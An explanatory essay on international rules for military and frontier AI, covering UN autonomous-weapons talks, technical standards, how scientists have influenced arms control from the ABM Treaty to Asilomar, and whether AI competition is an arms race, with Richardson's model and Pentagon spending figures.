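# Scientists, Standards Bodies and International Rules for AI: Norms, Channels of Influence and the Arms-Race Debate

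## Norms, standards and arms control: the basic terms

International rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are the treaties, declarations, technical standards and unwritten expectations that governments and companies use to try to control what AI systems do and who may use them. Diplomats write most of the legal texts, but scientists and engineers also influence the rules. They sign open letters, turn down certain work, sit on advisory panels, meet colleagues from rival countries in private, draft standards and work out how one state could check on another. The rules are new and mostly weak. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but no treaty yet deals specifically with them. On 21 November 2026 they gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*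 (2026).

### Two subjects under one name

People who talk about "international rules for AI" may mean either of two things. One is military AI, the use of AI in weapons and military decisions. Its best-known part is the autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), where state delegations discuss these weapons in Geneva, uses a similar working description. It still counts a weapon as autonomous if an operator has set in advance what the weapon should look for. The description doesn't mention AI, so it could cover a weapon running ordinary hand-written code as well as a cheap drone with a small image-recognition program.

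Military AI also includes systems that do not fire weapons. Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), pointed to early warning, information gathering and reconnaissance, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). He said that because AI is gradually spreading to so many tasks, it is hard to tell when people lose control.

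The other subject is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies build them, mainly in the United States and China, and sell them to people who write software, do research or answer mail. The worries are misuse, systems that act against their makers' intentions, and competition that leaves little time for testing. Proposed rules therefore concern training and release: how much compute (the computing power used to train or run a model) a developer may use, which tests a model must pass, and who may have access to it. Whether the competition is an "arms race" depends on how the term is defined.

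Controls on autonomous weapons and controls on frontier AI are separate subjects. A treaty could ban every autonomous weapon without restricting frontier AI, and a cap on compute could halt the largest training runs while factories kept making self-guiding drones. The subjects overlap when an armed force buys a general-purpose model for planning or intelligence work. The law of war then governs how the force uses the model, while the developer's terms of use may govern whether the force can get it. Even so, an argument that holds for one subject need not hold for the other, so it helps to identify which one a proposal concerns.

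### One wish, several kinds of rule

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or firms should behave, whether or not it is written down. Writing a rule down does not ensure that anyone follows it. States or experts can put an expectation in writing in several forms. A treaty is a written agreement that international law makes binding on the states that join it. A voluntary declaration, or political pledge, is a public statement of intent with no legal force. A technical standard is a published specification, agreed by experts in a recognised body, for making a product, running a process or carrying out a test. It is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

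The wordings below all express the same goal, that a person should be able to stop an autonomous weapon after launching it. They are illustrations, and no state or standards body has adopted them.

| Kind of text | How the wish might read | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty duty | "Each Party shall ensure that a human operator can halt an attack by an autonomous weapon system in time to prevent it." | The state has broken international law, and other parties can hold it to account. |
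| Political pledge | "We intend to keep the ability to halt autonomous weapon systems in service with our forces." | The government loses face. Nobody has a legal claim. |
| Technical standard | "The weapon ceases to engage targets within 2 seconds of the stop command. After 10 seconds without contact with the operator, it disarms itself. Test: 3,000 stop commands without a failure." | The product fails the test. Legal consequences follow only where a law or contract requires the standard. |

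The treaty wording is binding, but "in time" could mean half a second or half an hour, and two governments could argue over it for years. The pledge is the easiest of the three to obtain and to abandon. Only the standard is specific enough for an engineer to build to and for a laboratory to fail a weapon that doesn't meet it. Its figure of 3,000 is roughly the number of faultless trials a tester needs to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the stop command fails less than once in a thousand times. That conclusion holds only if the trials are independent and resemble battlefield conditions. The standard alone also does not oblige any army to buy weapons that meet it.

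The closest existing text to a requirement that people be able to call off an autonomous weapon is weaker than supporters of such a requirement would like. In the draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that states "should" ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" have a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. The word "should" makes this a recommendation, whereas the delegations used "shall", "must" and "it is prohibited" elsewhere in the draft to express duties. The words "and/or" matter as much, because a weapon with a timer that disarms it after an hour would satisfy the clause even if nobody could call it off during that hour.

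Campaigners and governments dispute such phrases because the wording can later determine whether anyone has an obligation. One part of the draft lists reviews, tests and training that states should carry out "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the Geneva delegates, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, asked them to delete those words because it wanted the measures themselves to become obligations. Turkey's delegate took the opposite position in remarks on the group's final report, recorded in a United Nations transcript, saying that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control of a weapon. Both positions are possible because the text has no settled legal status. The group's task, according to the CCW (2025), is to formulate "a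 set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

A voluntary or non-binding rule can also lead to a binding one. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, described the Geneva draft as a non-binding text that could open the way to negotiations on prohibitions. A legislature can make a voluntary standard mandatory by citing it in a statute, and a defence ministry can do the same in a purchase contract. This is one reason engineers with no interest in diplomacy may end up helping to make law.

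### Who makes the rules

States make treaties, and for many weapons they do so through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes it as a framework convention with five protocols, each on a specific kind of weapon. A rule on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) works under this convention. Its "governmental experts" are delegations that speak for their states, so its conclusions are bargains between governments and carry no independent scientific authority. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's "rolling text" records provisional rough consensus and has gone through several versions. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations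 transcript (2026).

The UN General Assembly includes all 193 UN members, even those outside the CCW, and its resolutions on such matters are recommendations.

The CCW decides by consensus, which means any one party can block a text by objecting. The General Assembly usually decides by majority vote, so a text can pass despite opposition, but the states that opposed it can then ignore the result.

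Both methods were used within a few days in November 2026. In Geneva, Løvold reports, a plan to "negotiate" a "protocol" on autonomous weapons was weakened overnight to "elaborate" an "instrument", with Russia opposing the word "negotiate". Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the agreed wording is a matter of record. Four days later, in New York, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance over American and European objections, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The 79 states in favour were 43% of the 183 that took part. That draft covered only non-military uses of AI. Resolutions on autonomous weapons draw far more support in the Assembly, as the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*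 indicates, but those 163 states could not turn their votes into a treaty at the CCW.

Governments also meet at summits, which usually end in a declaration. The host chooses whom to invite and can leave out a state that would block agreement. The declaration has no legal force and covers only those who sign it. The first summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, ended in such a declaration. In the same year, the United States launched a political declaration on military AI for other states to endorse.

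Standards bodies are organisations that draft and publish technical standards. The names that recur are ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), ITU (the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency), IEEE (a professional association of engineers) and CEN-CENELEC (two European bodies that work together). Engineers, many of them employed by companies, do much of the drafting. The resulting standards can also be used in diplomacy. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a paper in which Brazil suggested an IEEE standard on ethically driven robotics as a building block for the Geneva talks. The standard is "ontological", which means that it defines terms and how they relate to one another. Delegations that cannot agree on a ban might still benefit from using words in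 the same sense.

Finally, companies write rules for themselves and their customers. They set conditions of use, decide which tests a model must pass before release, and choose which safeguards to build in. According to ABC News, Geiss argued that their design decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate within international law. UNIDIR is therefore preparing voluntary guidelines for industry, and has arranged to consult defence firms, software developers, subcontractors, investors, governments and academics. The guidelines would express a norm for firms but would not be backed by a treaty or a testable specification.

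### Limits, and steps short of limits

Arms control means agreed limits on developing, testing, holding or using weapons. The Geneva draft limits several of these activities. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon if users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law of war requires. Under another clause, states shall refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully, apart from the minimum needed for training and for developing countermeasures. A state that believes it can use its weapons lawfully may still build as many as it likes, because the draft sets no numerical limits like those in nuclear treaties.

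Verification is the technical and legal means by which parties check whether the other side is keeping to a limit. Inspectors can count missiles or look into a silo, but the relevant feature of an autonomous weapon is often in its software. Two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the program requires an operator's approval before it attacks.

Confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of an exercise, a hotline or an exchange of data, lower the risk of misjudgement without limiting any weapon. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel is meant to let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its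 models. The agreement requires neither country to give up a model or a weapon, which helps to explain why two rivals could reach it. A warning is useful only if someone with authority reads it in time. As of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

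### The technical communities

At least four groups supply the technical knowledge behind these rules. They work under different pressures and do not share a single view.

Academic researchers' careers depend on publication and reputation, and they can usually criticise a government or a company without losing their posts. Some campaign openly. ABC News reported that Max Tegmark, a machine-learning specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained after the November conference that states had settled for talking about autonomous weapons "for the 14th year". But academics often lack access to the newest military and commercial systems. Company researchers and engineers have that access, but their employers have products to sell and secrets to protect, and many of these researchers and engineers will find a rule reasonable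 if it burdens a competitor more than their own firm. Scientists in government laboratories may see classified designs and test results, but the ministries they answer to decide what they may tell the public. Standards experts overlap with all of these groups, since most have a main job elsewhere. Their distinctive concern is clear wording and a test that any competent laboratory can repeat.

The stop command shows how these interests conflict over a single line of text. An academic would want the full test results published. A company engineer would ask what 3,000 trials cost and whether an outside tester gets to see the source code. A standards expert would object that nobody can time ten seconds without "contact" until the word is defined. A government scientist might oppose publishing the line at all, because an enemy who reads that the weapon disarms itself after ten seconds without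 contact would learn that ten seconds of jamming will defeat it.

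## When governments listen to experts

Few ministers can judge whether ten seconds is a safe delay for a stop command, so they ask someone who can. A small branch of political science has studied for decades whom they ask and whether the answer changes what they do. The sociologist Burkart Holzner used its central term, "epistemic community", in 1968, but most later scholars work from the definition in Haas (1992), the *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*. An epistemic community ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge") is a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need.

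Expertise alone doesn't make a group an epistemic community. Members also share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging whether a claim is sound, and a policy project. In Haas's example, economists are a profession, while Keynesian economists may form an epistemic community because they agree on how an economy works and what governments should do about it. So understanding AI isn't enough to make people members of one epistemic community. Haas also proposed telling members from lobbyists by how they respond to evidence that undermines their beliefs about causes. Members would withdraw from the debate and lobbyists would carry on, though withdrawing is a lot to expect of people who have given years to a cause.

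### How an idea got into a treaty

In the best-known case, a group of American strategists and physicists came to believe in the 1950s and 1960s that defending a country against nuclear missiles could make war more likely. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them builds a defence that can stop 100. The defence is nearly useless against a full attack, since 900 warheads get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the enemy's warheads on the ground, the enemy can reply with only 100, and the defence stops them all. The defence therefore does most for a country that starts the war. The rival, seeing this, will either build more missiles or fire early in a crisis, before it loses the ones it has.

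Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced how this belief became part of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site. Haas's general theory describes the steps in this process.

Governments start listening to experts when they are uncertain. In nuclear strategy, for example, nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so generals had little experience to draw on, and leaders based their expectations on theories and abstract models. Haas used "uncertainty" to mean more than missing data. Leaders can list what might happen but can't attach odds to it, and they may not know which policy would serve their own interests.

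Governments seek advice when they are uncertain, often after a shock. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and within weeks President Eisenhower had brought a committee of scientists into the White House. One of them, the engineer Jerome Wiesner, had just directed the staff of a government study on surviving a nuclear attack. In a later account quoted in Adler's notes, Wiesner said the study had convinced him that no defence could really protect the American people in a global nuclear war.

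The advisers then changed the question, which Haas calls framing. Analysts such as Albert Wohlstetter at the RAND Corporation, which did research mainly for the US Air Force, and the economist Thomas Schelling asked how to leave neither side with a reason to strike first. Others had been asking how to win a nuclear war or how to abolish the weapons. Most senior officers found the analysts' theories odd, according to Adler.

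Good arguments had more influence because some of the experts who made them joined the government. Wiesner became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, and former RAND analysts took jobs in the Pentagon. Haas considers this step very important because officials can build their beliefs into budgets and negotiating instructions long after the original crisis has passed.

The last step, spreading the idea to the Soviet Union, was slow. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would drive both countries to build more missiles. By McNamara's account, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and offence immoral. Five years later the Soviet government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

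Adler found that this community was a collection of factions with some common ground against shared opponents. Some of its scientists wanted full disarmament and accepted arms control as a stopgap. Although members had different long-term goals, it was enough that they agreed on the next step.

### Conditions for being heard

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, sorted the findings of later studies into five groups of conditions. Experts persuade more easily when:

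- the issue is uncertain and politically prominent, or existing policy has visibly failed;
- they can reach the people who decide, and can anticipate what other players want;
- they arrive early enough to set the terms of debate, or work on technical stages that politicians leave alone;
- their coalition has high professional standing and is more cohesive than its competitors;
- the field has respected numbers, deals with natural systems more than social ones, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.

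The list summarizes other people's research, while Cross's own hypothesis is about cohesion. She argued that epistemic communities range from weak to strong, whereas scholars had treated them as either present or absent. In her view, common training, personal ties and professional norms help members overcome their disagreements and take a common position.

The list calls for some caution because most of the studies behind it looked at a single case, and one of them, on acid rain policy in the European Union, by its own account chose an easy test. The conditions can also work against each other. A crisis makes ministers want advice, but it also brings in generals, party leaders and voters, which ends the technical stage.

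### The AI community in 2020 and in 2026

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) applied the five conditions to researchers, engineers and campaigners working on AI, mostly in American and European laboratories. Belfield judged all five favourable but was unsure how long they would remain so. Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and was close to the people under study. The right-hand column below is an inference from later events.

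| Condition | Belfield in 2020 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, prominent issue | Yes, though the sense of crisis might fade | Holds. New models keep raising new questions. |
| Access to decision-makers | Good, in firms and in governments | Holds, but counts for less where one state can block a text |
| Data, and fit with existing institutions | Mostly good; no figures on harm from autonomous weapons | Mixed. Tests of frontier models have multiplied, but governments also see AI as a source of national power. |
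| Early or technical stage | Yes, but the terms of debate would set | Weaker for weapons, better for frontier AI |
| Cohesion | Fairly strong; the main open question | Weaker |

Scientists' opportunity to shape the debate has narrowed most clearly on autonomous weapons. In 2015 an open letter could help decide what diplomats argued about. By 2026 the delegations in Geneva had a draft, fixed positions and a dispute over the word "negotiate", which left scientists few openings for new arguments. Access to the delegations also gives scientists less influence than it appears to, because the CCW decides by consensus.

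Leading AI researchers now disagree in public. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work on neural networks behind today's AI. Since 2023 Hinton and Bengio have warned that advanced AI could threaten human survival, while LeCun has dismissed the idea. Ministers can therefore quote whichever expert supports the view they prefer. Belfield had foreseen a related split, in which people who wanted an accommodation with the military would be better organised than those who opposed it.

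Belfield's forecast for the campaign against "killer robots", launched in 2013, looks too hopeful. The campaign seemed to have prospects similar to those of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns at the same stage. Those two campaigns each won a treaty within about five years by going outside the CCW. The killer robots campaign was already in its seventh year when Belfield wrote, and it still has no treaty thirteen years after its launch.

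Belfield also attributes the community's successes to bargaining power, which is the ability to harm the other side if it refuses to agree, while avoiding or absorbing harm oneself. It works without persuading anyone. AI staff had this power because they were scarce and employers needed to keep them. After about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against a Pentagon contract, the company decided not to renew it. Estimates of the world's supply of AI specialists at the time ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, depending on who was counted, and newcomers with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general.

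Using a framework from labour economics, Belfield found that most conditions favoured the staff. Their skills were hard to replace, their products needed constant upkeep, and firms that sell to the public fear bad publicity more than firms such as Palantir, which sells mainly to large clients. But the structure of bargaining favoured management, because few workers had a union and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

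This power has probably weakened since 2020, at least for ordinary engineers. Most students who began a doctorate that year have finished, so more trained people are available. AI tools also now write much of the code that junior staff used to write, a form of replacement that Belfield's analysis did not consider. Top researchers are still scarce, and the press reported in 2025 that Meta had offered a few of them more than $100 million. These few may have more leverage than anyone had in 2020, while the thousands who sign letters have less.

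Scarce staff can also stop only their own employer. Belfield's appendix treats American military AI as a game among employees, managers and the government, in which nothing changes unless all three agree. That gives employees a veto as long as the government needs their particular companies, but a defence ministry can instead go to a firm whose engineers joined to build weapons. The analysis covers the United States and Europe, so it can't show whether anything similar would work in China, as it would have to for any agreement between rivals.

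### Four attempts, 1945 to 1975

The conditions should help explain cases that were not chosen to illustrate them. Four famous cases suggest that they do, to some extent.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, urged the government not to drop it on Japan without warning. The Franck Report, named after their chairman, the physicist James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. It warned that a surprise attack would set off an arms race, since Soviet scientists could catch up within a few years. Franck took the report to Washington but failed to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. The report also came late, because Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used without warning. Nor were scientists united. Later that month the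 committee's scientific panel, which included Robert Oppenheimer, reported that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The Franck Report's forecast was good, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but its accuracy did not make it more influential.

A year later, some members of the same scientific community had ample access to government. Oppenheimer was among the consultants who largely wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which proposed that an international body should control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. That June, the US government presented a version to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan, named after the financier Bernard Baruch, who had added penalties for violators that no state could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first,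 and the plan was never adopted.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects several lessons that scholars have drawn from that failure. Zaidi and Dafoe found that the years 1944 to 1951 were a rare opening in which powerful people took radical proposals seriously, and that Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic manoeuvring closed it. Boudreaux and colleagues blamed the bargain itself, which Moscow saw as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The timing was good, then, and the experts were reasonably united, but they had persuaded only one of the two governments that mattered. Cross's list includes anticipating what other players want, but no advice on what experts should do when a rival's interests conflict with their proposals.

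The Pugwash conferences tried to close that gap. In 1957, 22 scientists, including Americans and Soviets, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons, and the meetings continued through the Cold War. Several American participants later advised presidents. The Soviet participants belonged to an academy that reported to the state, so they were unlikely to be dissidents but were useful as messengers. Organisers of today's US–Chinese expert talks hope their participants can play the same role. It also helped that the Pugwash meetings began more than a decade before the ABM negotiations, since the two sides disagreed about missile defence for years.

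Pugwash's achievements are harder to establish. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, drafted a memorandum for his academy's leadership that credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty. He was writing to his superiors about the value of his own work, so the list is weak evidence that the meetings caused the treaties, though it is better evidence that Soviet scientists had a way to pass ideas to people above them.

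Biologists had the easiest task. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with laboratory precautions matched to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned much of this agreement into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. It helped that the technique was two years old and almost no company depended on it. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, opposed the restrictions, but the NIH could still enforce them on him.

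Asilomar is a popular precedent for AI, but it proves less than people often assume, because the scientists were limiting their own experiments and no government had to give up a weapon. The organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda. In the same years, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

### Would the governments have done it anyway?

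When experts get the policy they want, a sceptic can argue that the state already wanted it and used the experts to justify it. Haas accepted that leaders sometimes seek advice to legitimise a decision, and that they can share the blame with the experts if the policy fails. Haas also conceded that studies of science advice had generally found only small, temporary effects. Among the critics Cross reviewed, Krebs suspected that experts may serve their own careers or their country's strategic interest, and Sebenius and Dunlop argued that experts end up bargaining like any other political group.

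Even the ABM Treaty has rival explanations. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argued that the superpowers negotiated both to seek strategic stability and to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters succeeded because they could present it as serving disarmament, stability and advantage at once. The United States also had domestic reasons to negotiate, since its missile defence system was expensive, drew protests and only narrowly survived a Senate vote in 1969. Soviet leaders may have been moved more by fear of American technology than by American strategic theory.

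Researchers could use Haas's own method to tell the two explanations apart. They would compare what leaders wanted before and after hearing the advice, look for credible options that the experts closed off, and check whether states without an active expert community behaved differently. Advice would count for more if it went against the interests of the experts or their employers. Haas gives the example of atmospheric scientists at a company who stood by their findings on ozone against its immediate economic interest. By the same reasoning, a government that accepts limits only on weapons it has no plans to build has given little evidence that experts persuaded it.

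This evidence supports the American half of the ABM story fairly well. A wish to save money or keep other countries down could have led to many agreements, but it does not obviously lead to one that deliberately leaves both populations undefended. That feature came from the strategists. The evidence for the Soviet half is much weaker. Kosygin rejected the theory in 1967 and his government signed in 1972, but the signature alone doesn't show whether he had changed his mind or had decided that he would lose a race to build defences. Records of what Soviet officials said to one another, and when, would be better evidence of his reasons than conference papers.

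My best reading would be that interest decided whether there was a treaty and experts did much to decide what was in it.

The treaty's end fits that reading. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, a North Korean missile test and worries about Iraq and Iran led the Clinton administration to seek changes to allow a limited defence. When the talks failed, President George W. Bush abandoned the treaty. Washington's main worry had shifted to a different threat, although the strategists' argument about first strikes was unchanged.

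### How far the nuclear comparison stretches

Most of this evidence comes from the history of nuclear weapons, which also informs much of the thinking about AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history and found that the same weaknesses in the comparison recurred. Unlike nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of military technology, AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is harder to detect and monitor than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear work from early on. AI also changes faster than institutions respond, and there is no agreement on its dangers comparable to the reaction after Hiroshima. Many of the works therefore express doubt that governments could simply copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

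Hatz still defends the comparison because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and warnings against repeating failures such as the Baruch Plan, and because it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. A difference between the two technologies can also be instructive if it shows why a policy that worked for one would fail for the other. This is reasonable, but it makes the analogy hard to fault, since similarities and differences both count in its favour. The review also included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so it was unlikely to include authors who thought the exercise pointless.

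The disagreement about danger is probably the difference that most weakens expert influence. Franck and Oppenheimer disagreed about how to use the bomb, but both knew what it would do to a city. AI researchers dispute what the worst harm would be and whether it is likely, so they lack the shared beliefs about causes that Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires. They also have less time to reach agreement. The arms controllers had almost fifteen years between Sputnik and the ABM Treaty, and missiles remained the subject of debate throughout.

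## Whether AI competition is an arms race

Scholars still dispute whether AI competition is an arms race, partly over the facts and partly over what the term means. Arms controllers in the 1960s could agree that they were watching an arms race because both superpowers kept adding missiles that satellites could count.

### What counts as an arms race

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up military power unusually fast, each partly in reaction to the other.

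In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a threshold for how fast military spending must grow to count as an arms race, and Scharre (2021) applied it to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. In Wallace's account, military spending normally grows by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as 20 to 25%. Wallace also required the rivals to have roughly comparable capabilities, and excluded growth that came from domestic causes. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for some rapid rise.

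Suppose two neighbouring countries each double their fleets of military drones in a year. If each did so because of the other's purchases, they are in an arms race. If each did so after watching the same war elsewhere, and would have bought the drones whatever the other did, they are modernising in parallel. They face a security dilemma if one country buys drones for its own defence and the other feels less safe and responds. The response might be an alliance or a modest purchase, so a security dilemma doesn't always become an arms race. If the drones were instead crop sprayers that firms in both countries were trying to sell to the same farmers, the competition would be commercial, however fierce.

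### Richardson's model of reaction

Lewis Richardson, an English physicist and a pioneer of weather forecasting, wrote the reaction between two countries as a pair of equations. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give them as:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

x and y are the two countries' military spending, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's spending changes. The coefficient k measures how strongly that country reacts to its rival's spending, and a measures how strongly the burden of its own spending holds it back. The constant g stands for hostility and, more loosely, anything else that would make the country arm regardless of its rival's spending. For the second country, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

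If two identical countries have a = 0.4 and g = 1, with spending x measured in billions of dollars a year, their spending stops changing when kx + g = ax, or x = g / (a − k). With k = 0.3, each country settles at 1 / 0.1 = 10, or $10 billion a year. If neither reacts to the other, k is 0 and each settles at 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, or $2.5 billion. Mutual reaction therefore accounts for three quarters of the higher level, although neither country is more hostile in that case.

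Spending stabilizes only if ab is greater than kl, meaning that restraint outweighs fear. With k = 0.5, spending keeps growing, at a rate that approaches about 10% a year.

| Reaction (k) | Other motives (g) | Steady level (a = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | None: spending keeps growing |

The third row shows why spending totals can't be used to tell whether there is an arms race. Two countries that ignore each other but have strong motives of their own also end up at 10, and they get there sooner. Starting from nothing, each spends about 8.6 after five years, compared with 3.9 for the pair that react to each other. Someone who looked only at spending would probably conclude that the countries ignoring each other were the ones in an arms race.

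A permanent change in one country's spending would distinguish the two cases. If one country cut its spending by 1 for good, the other's steady level would fall by k/a, or 0.75, if k is 0.3, and would stay the same if k is 0. Such clean experiments are rare, so researchers have to rely on timing, internal records and the reasons officials give when they ask for money. PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson* cites the economist Ron Smith, who found some evidence that models of this kind describe the military spending of India and Pakistan.

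Real governments also react late. Faria and Martynyuk added a time lag and proved that even countries with enough restraint become unstable if the lag is too long. They also found that an earlier analysis had set the limit three times too high. In the example with k = 0.3, if time is in years, the limit is about 2.2 years, and beyond it spending swings ever more widely. This result assumes that each government is also slow to feel the burden of its own forces. If it were late only in seeing what its rival did, spending in the example would settle down however long the lag.

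### The case against the label

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. The researcher Heather Roff was at Cambridge when she criticised the arms-race framing in 2019. The argument that the two make between them runs as follows:

1. An arms race requires abnormal growth in the military power of rivals.
2. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and most of its uses are civilian.
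3. Nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships or missiles.
4. Military spending on AI has not grown at arms-race rates.
5. AI competition is therefore not an arms race, though it may still be dangerous.

Roff based this conclusion mainly on the second premise. *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (Mecklin, 2019) quotes her as saying that technological competition across whole economies as well as in warfare "is not really an arms race". Scharre adds that civilian uses may matter more to national power in the long run. During industrialisation, military strength followed from factories that mostly made non-military goods. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7% in Russia.

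This is a good argument against speaking of an arms race "in AI" as a whole, but a general-purpose technology can still be used in a narrower arms race. Steel was used for bridges and railways as well as battleships, and Britain and Germany still had a naval arms race before 1914. So the second premise can be true whether or not there is an arms race in autonomous weapons.

The third premise helps Scharre's side less than it seems to. If nobody can count AI systems, nobody can show whether there is a race. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, Scharre pointed out that a country can count a rival's aircraft but can't easily tell which side has the better algorithm for controlling a swarm of drones. This uncertainty may itself drive up spending. If each country in Richardson's example overestimates the other's forces by 20%, its effective reaction rises from 0.3 to 0.36, and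 the steady level rises from 10 to 25. If the overestimate is a third, there is no steady level.

Scientists on the Manhattan Project mistakenly thought they were in a race with Germany, and some of them later regretted their part in it. Belfield and Christian Ruhl argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) that better intelligence about Nazi Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project, which took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944.

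### Testing the spending premise

In 2021 Scharre used an estimate that the Pentagon had spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In the 2025 interview he put the share at roughly 1%. Both figures are shares of a budget, whereas Wallace's test concerns growth, and a small item can grow very fast. Size is also relevant, though, because a race that deserves comparison with the naval race before 1914 ought to involve large sums.

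More recent American figures appear in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The last row of the table comes from *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill.

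| Item | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request for AI (Transformer) | About $0.8 billion, 2021 | $1.8 billion, 2024 |
| Request for autonomous systems (DefenseScoop) | $13.4 billion, fiscal 2026 | $53.6 billion, fiscal 2027, including drone platforms and some logistics |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DefenseScoop) | $0.23 billion received, fiscal 2026 | $54.6 billion requested, fiscal 2027 |
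| Whole defence request (Bloomberg Government) | About $1.06 trillion (implied) | $1.5 trillion, a 42% rise |
| Drones and counter-drone systems (Senate committee) | Not given | $6.2 billion, fiscal 2027 |

The Pentagon's AI request grew by about 31% a year between 2021 and 2024, without adjusting for inflation. This is well above Wallace's threshold, although he meant it for whole military budgets. The request is far below the $5 billion that Scharre cited for 2020, which shows how much the total depends on what an analyst counts as AI.

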